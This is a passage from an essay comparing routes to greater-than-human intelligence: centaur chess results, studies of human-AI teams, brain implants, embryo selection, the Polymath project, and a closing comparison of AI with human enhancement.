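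In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with powerful computers. Hydra, a special-purpose chess machine, failed to reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below a typical grandmaster's.

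The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three moves, based on their own experience or on the programs' shared recommendations, and each explored different continuations. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared evaluations from different programs, whose tendencies they knew well. In the decisive game, which they won against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every program recommended a pawn move. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

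Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. But the amateurs were weak only when playing unaided. They specialized in using chess programs, and Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of computer games. They also came close to elimination in an earlier match, so a single tournament is weak evidence for a general rule.

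A larger comparison suggests that humans made a modest contribution. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 and almost as many by computers alone. It reports that freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's. On two measures of the average size of mistakes, they did slightly worse than the computers.

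Computers playing alone were already catching up with teams of people and computers. A team driven by Hydra won the second freestyle event, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). At the sixth, a program running by itself on 32 processors came first in the qualifying round (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), though mixed teams still dominated the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In a 2017 event, a program alone finished first and the best mixed team came third.

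People had helped by ruling out bad lines, to save the computer time, and by choosing between programs that disagreed. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported the economist Tyler Cowen's view that this help had been useful in 2008 but was becoming less so. Software eventually took over the choice between programs as well. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different styles, switches to another when one gets stuck, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

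Human help lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players may use any program and think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a 2017 game he won with a new move. Programs had missed it because it seemed to lose a piece, and the winning reply lay too far ahead for them to find. Neural-network programs then made such discoveries very rare. Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) noted that one of his two wins came from a clerical error and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited. The other 120 games produced one ordinary win. Edwards had found another plan that he thought might work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw.

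So many draws make it hard to tell whether people still add anything. If a program can already draw against any opponent, a human partner who improves its moves will usually still only draw.

### When a human partner helps

A simple calculation shows why a partner can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse. Suppose that an AI system gives the right answer a fraction *a* of the time. The person working with it corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes but spoils a fraction *s* of its right answers. The team is then right

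*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

of the time, and the person helps only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*. If the AI is right 73% of the time and the person corrects half its mistakes, they can spoil up to 18% of its right answers before the team does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is about half of one per cent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, cite an experiment in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When people had to recognise fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. When they had to classify pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. People who know a subject well also seem to know when to overrule the AI.

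The same pattern appeared when Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People and AI working together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both partners when the person was stronger (0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision.

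Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, probably because people doing their own part have less opportunity to make the AI's part worse.

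Some newer results are more favourable. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, while the language model GPT-4o got 71% and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. People who were better at judging what the AI knew gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

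The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* likewise reports that mixed groups diagnosed more than 2,100 written cases more accurately than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. These results show that people and AI together can outperform either alone. But both models in the first study were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

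In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated mixed chess teams by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned through self-play. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 points per game against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 0.35, while a team with a chooser trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.54. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither that chooser nor a chess expert program could make the team better than Leela alone. A chooser that could foresee the opponent's replies still produced large gains, which shows that the weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but the practical choosers could not identify those cases.

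avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. Chess already contradicts the number, since Edwards found his new move twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. One commenter objected that chess, with its limited options and no hidden information, is a poor guide to other work. Another difference matters more for Vinge's argument. In chess the rules fix the goal, so Brin's human partner, who supplies desires and aims, has nothing to do. People may remain necessary for deciding what is worth doing long after they stop being useful for working out how to do it.

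### Brain-computer interfaces

Some supporters of amplification hope that a faster connection to machines would make people better partners for them. In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second directly from the brain would greatly help people disabled by strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second.

Implants have started to help such patients at much lower rates. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, controlled a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second, close to what most people manage with a mouse. The company had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025. Other groups decode attempted speech. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. That is about 5 bits per second, using the common estimate of one bit per letter of English.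 In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reached 97.5% accuracy at about half the speed, with a man who has the nerve disease ALS. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none has made a healthy person more intelligent.

Better electrodes may not change that. In a 2024 paper, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people type, play video games and solve puzzles at only about 10 bits per second, because that is roughly how fast the brain makes choices. If they are right, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused.

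The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second, as Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that our limit is how quickly we can make sense of information. Surgery to deliver information faster would therefore give a healthy person little that a screen could not.

A connection that worked directly with memories or half-formed ideas might avoid both limits, but engineers would need to know how a particular brain stores them. Vinge realised that adding to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder than plugging into them. He suggested giving animal embryos access to a computer so that their brains could learn to use the connection as they formed. Even if this worked, it would be useless for adults and would take a whole childhood.

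### Embryo selection

Biological enhancement can be slower still. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation. A laboratory would read each embryo's DNA, add up the small effects of many genetic variants on intelligence, and implant the embryo with the highest total.

They assumed that the usable genetic differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points on average (1.54 × 7.5).

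| Choice | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos adds less than the one before. The largest gains require repeated selection in the laboratory. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made in this way, but by 2025 nobody had done it with people. The figures for many generations of selection are hard to interpret, because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody knows what 130 points above the average would mean.

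The estimates assume much better genetic predictions than anyone had in 2014. In a 2019 study, Ehud Karavani and colleagues found that selecting embryos with the predictors then available would gain only about 2.5 IQ points. They also studied height, which genes predict better than IQ, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families. Predictors have since improved, and in October 2024 The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect was telling couples that selecting among ten embryos would gain more than six IQ points. No one has confirmed a gain of that size in children born after selection, and the first of them are still very young.

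Even the larger gains would mostly make exceptional people more common. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, raising everyone's score by 15 points would produce about 43 times as many people above 160. That could greatly speed up research without creating any mind beyond the existing human range.

The delay is harder to reduce. A child conceived today would probably not begin a research career until after 2050. Even Ege Erdil's comparatively cautious median forecast puts full automation in 2040, when that child would be about 13. Repeated selection could fit many genetic generations into a few years, but the resulting person would still have to grow up and go to school.

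### Polymath

Human networks need no new biology. The education futurist John Moravec reports in *The Singularity and schools* that Vinge found the successes of crowdsourcing "astounding". Vinge saw great potential in connecting seven billion people who are good at different things.

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by thinking aloud together. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. If a player fills a fixed share of the squares, even 1%, then on a board with enough dimensions those squares must include a complete line, however the player chose them. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

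The Polymath project began on 1 February. Anyone could post an idea in public, however incomplete, and others could correct or extend it. After 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably found a new proof of a difficult theorem. Twenty-seven people had contributed about 800 substantial comments, totalling 170,000 words. They ranged from schoolteachers to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and published the proof under the shared name D. H. J. Polymath.

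However, 27 people is a small crowd. A few experts did much of the work, and the discussion moved so quickly that newcomers struggled to join. Communication gets harder as a group grows. Twenty-seven people form 351 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, so no one in a large group can follow everyone else. A later Polymath project greatly improved a theorem about gaps between prime numbers in 2013, but several others stalled.

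Software can reduce the problem of trust. In 2024 Terence Tao, a participant in the original project, started another to settle 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply others. Contributors could use one another's results without reading the proofs because the Lean software checked them. But automated provers answered most of the questions, so the method that made it easier for people to work together also shifted more of the work to machines.

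By 2026 machines could produce mathematical ideas on a much larger scale. Claude wrote 14 million tokens while finding the core of its 3-SAT algorithm, about 60 times as much text as all the Polymath comments. The amount of text is a poor measure of thought, and much of it may have led nowhere. But running more copies of a model requires only more computers, whereas Gowers had to find people who had the right knowledge and were free for a month.

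### Comparing the routes

| | Artificial intelligence | People with computers or implants | Embryo selection | Human networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Rises with better chips and software | Human speed for the person's part | Human speed | Human speed, with many people working at once |
| Copying | Minutes, if computers are available | Easy for software, impossible for people | Genes can be copied, education cannot | Rules and software can be copied, members cannot |
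| Room for growth | Very large | Limited by the person's part | Tens of IQ points per round at most | A few billion people |
| One improvement cycle | Weeks to months | Months for software, years for implants | 20 to 30 years, unless laboratories repeat selection | Days to years |
| Reliance on people | Large but falling | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Who stays in control | Developers at first, later uncertain | The user, as long as overruling the machine is worthwhile | The enhanced people | Members, or whoever runs the network |

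In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected some progress on every route but thought machines would probably be the first to far surpass people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles per second. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres per second and through optical cables more than a million times as fast. Computers can also be as big as a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull. Software is easier to edit than a brain, and its copies can share a goal and pass on what they learn.

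Bostrom thought the human routes had more immediate problems. Biological enhancement takes a generation, implants offer healthy people little benefit relative to the risk of surgery, and networks improve gradually. He did expect better education and enhancement to speed up science, including AI research, so a generation of brilliant people might build a superhuman machine.

The comparison between neurons and processors exaggerates the difference in thinking speed. The brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once, and a language model needs billions of operations to produce each word. Models write much faster than people, but nowhere near ten million times as fast.

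Bostrom's points about size and copying also concern how far each route could eventually go, and the route that could go furthest may not be the first to surpass human ability. In 2014, Vinge's argument from the brain could reasonably favour enhancing humans, because brains already worked and nobody knew how to write the software for a general AI. Results since then favour Bostrom. Machines have solved famous problems in mathematics, while implants have helped patients move a cursor and speak.

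Vinge accepted much of this. He told Marshall that machines would probably allow much faster and larger minds than biology, and in 2010 he noted that the machine side of a network has far more room to grow than the human side. He hoped that people could at least keep up with the early stages and influence them. If machines pulled ahead, he thought they should still welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

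That hope depends on people having real influence, which taking part does not guarantee. In freestyle chess, human players could always overrule the program. Once the programs were good enough, overruling them usually made the team weaker, so competition rewarded players who left the decisions to the machine. Managers at a company that works with AI may face the same pressure, formally approving every decision but losing business whenever they change one. People would then keep control only if laws or customers required it, or if they focused on setting goals, where a machine's greater skill does not give it the right to decide.

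### Where the routes merge

Vinge expected all the routes to mix, and the most advanced systems of 2026 are hard to assign to just one. Language models learn from text that billions of people wrote, much of it posted online for one another, so the network route supplied the raw material for the AI route. But a trained model can run without the people who wrote that text, so it belongs on the AI route if the test is whether the programs could still do the work alone.

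AI systems also form networks. Developers divide large jobs among many agents, which propose, criticise and combine ideas much as the Polymath participants did. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone, and it used a group of AI agents for most of the work. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the selected papers and extracted the measurements, while Vaccaro and colleagues designed the process and checked small samples.

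The Riemann hypothesis would be equally hard to classify. Vinge once suggested to Marshall that if the singularity came through amplification, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a chequebook. The proof, when it came, was partly a success for amplification, because Levent Alpöge had guided the search for months and Claude had supplied much of the mathematics. But Vinge's enhanced person would understand the proof, whereas nobody can yet explain Alpöge's, which consists of 17 million lines that a computer can check.
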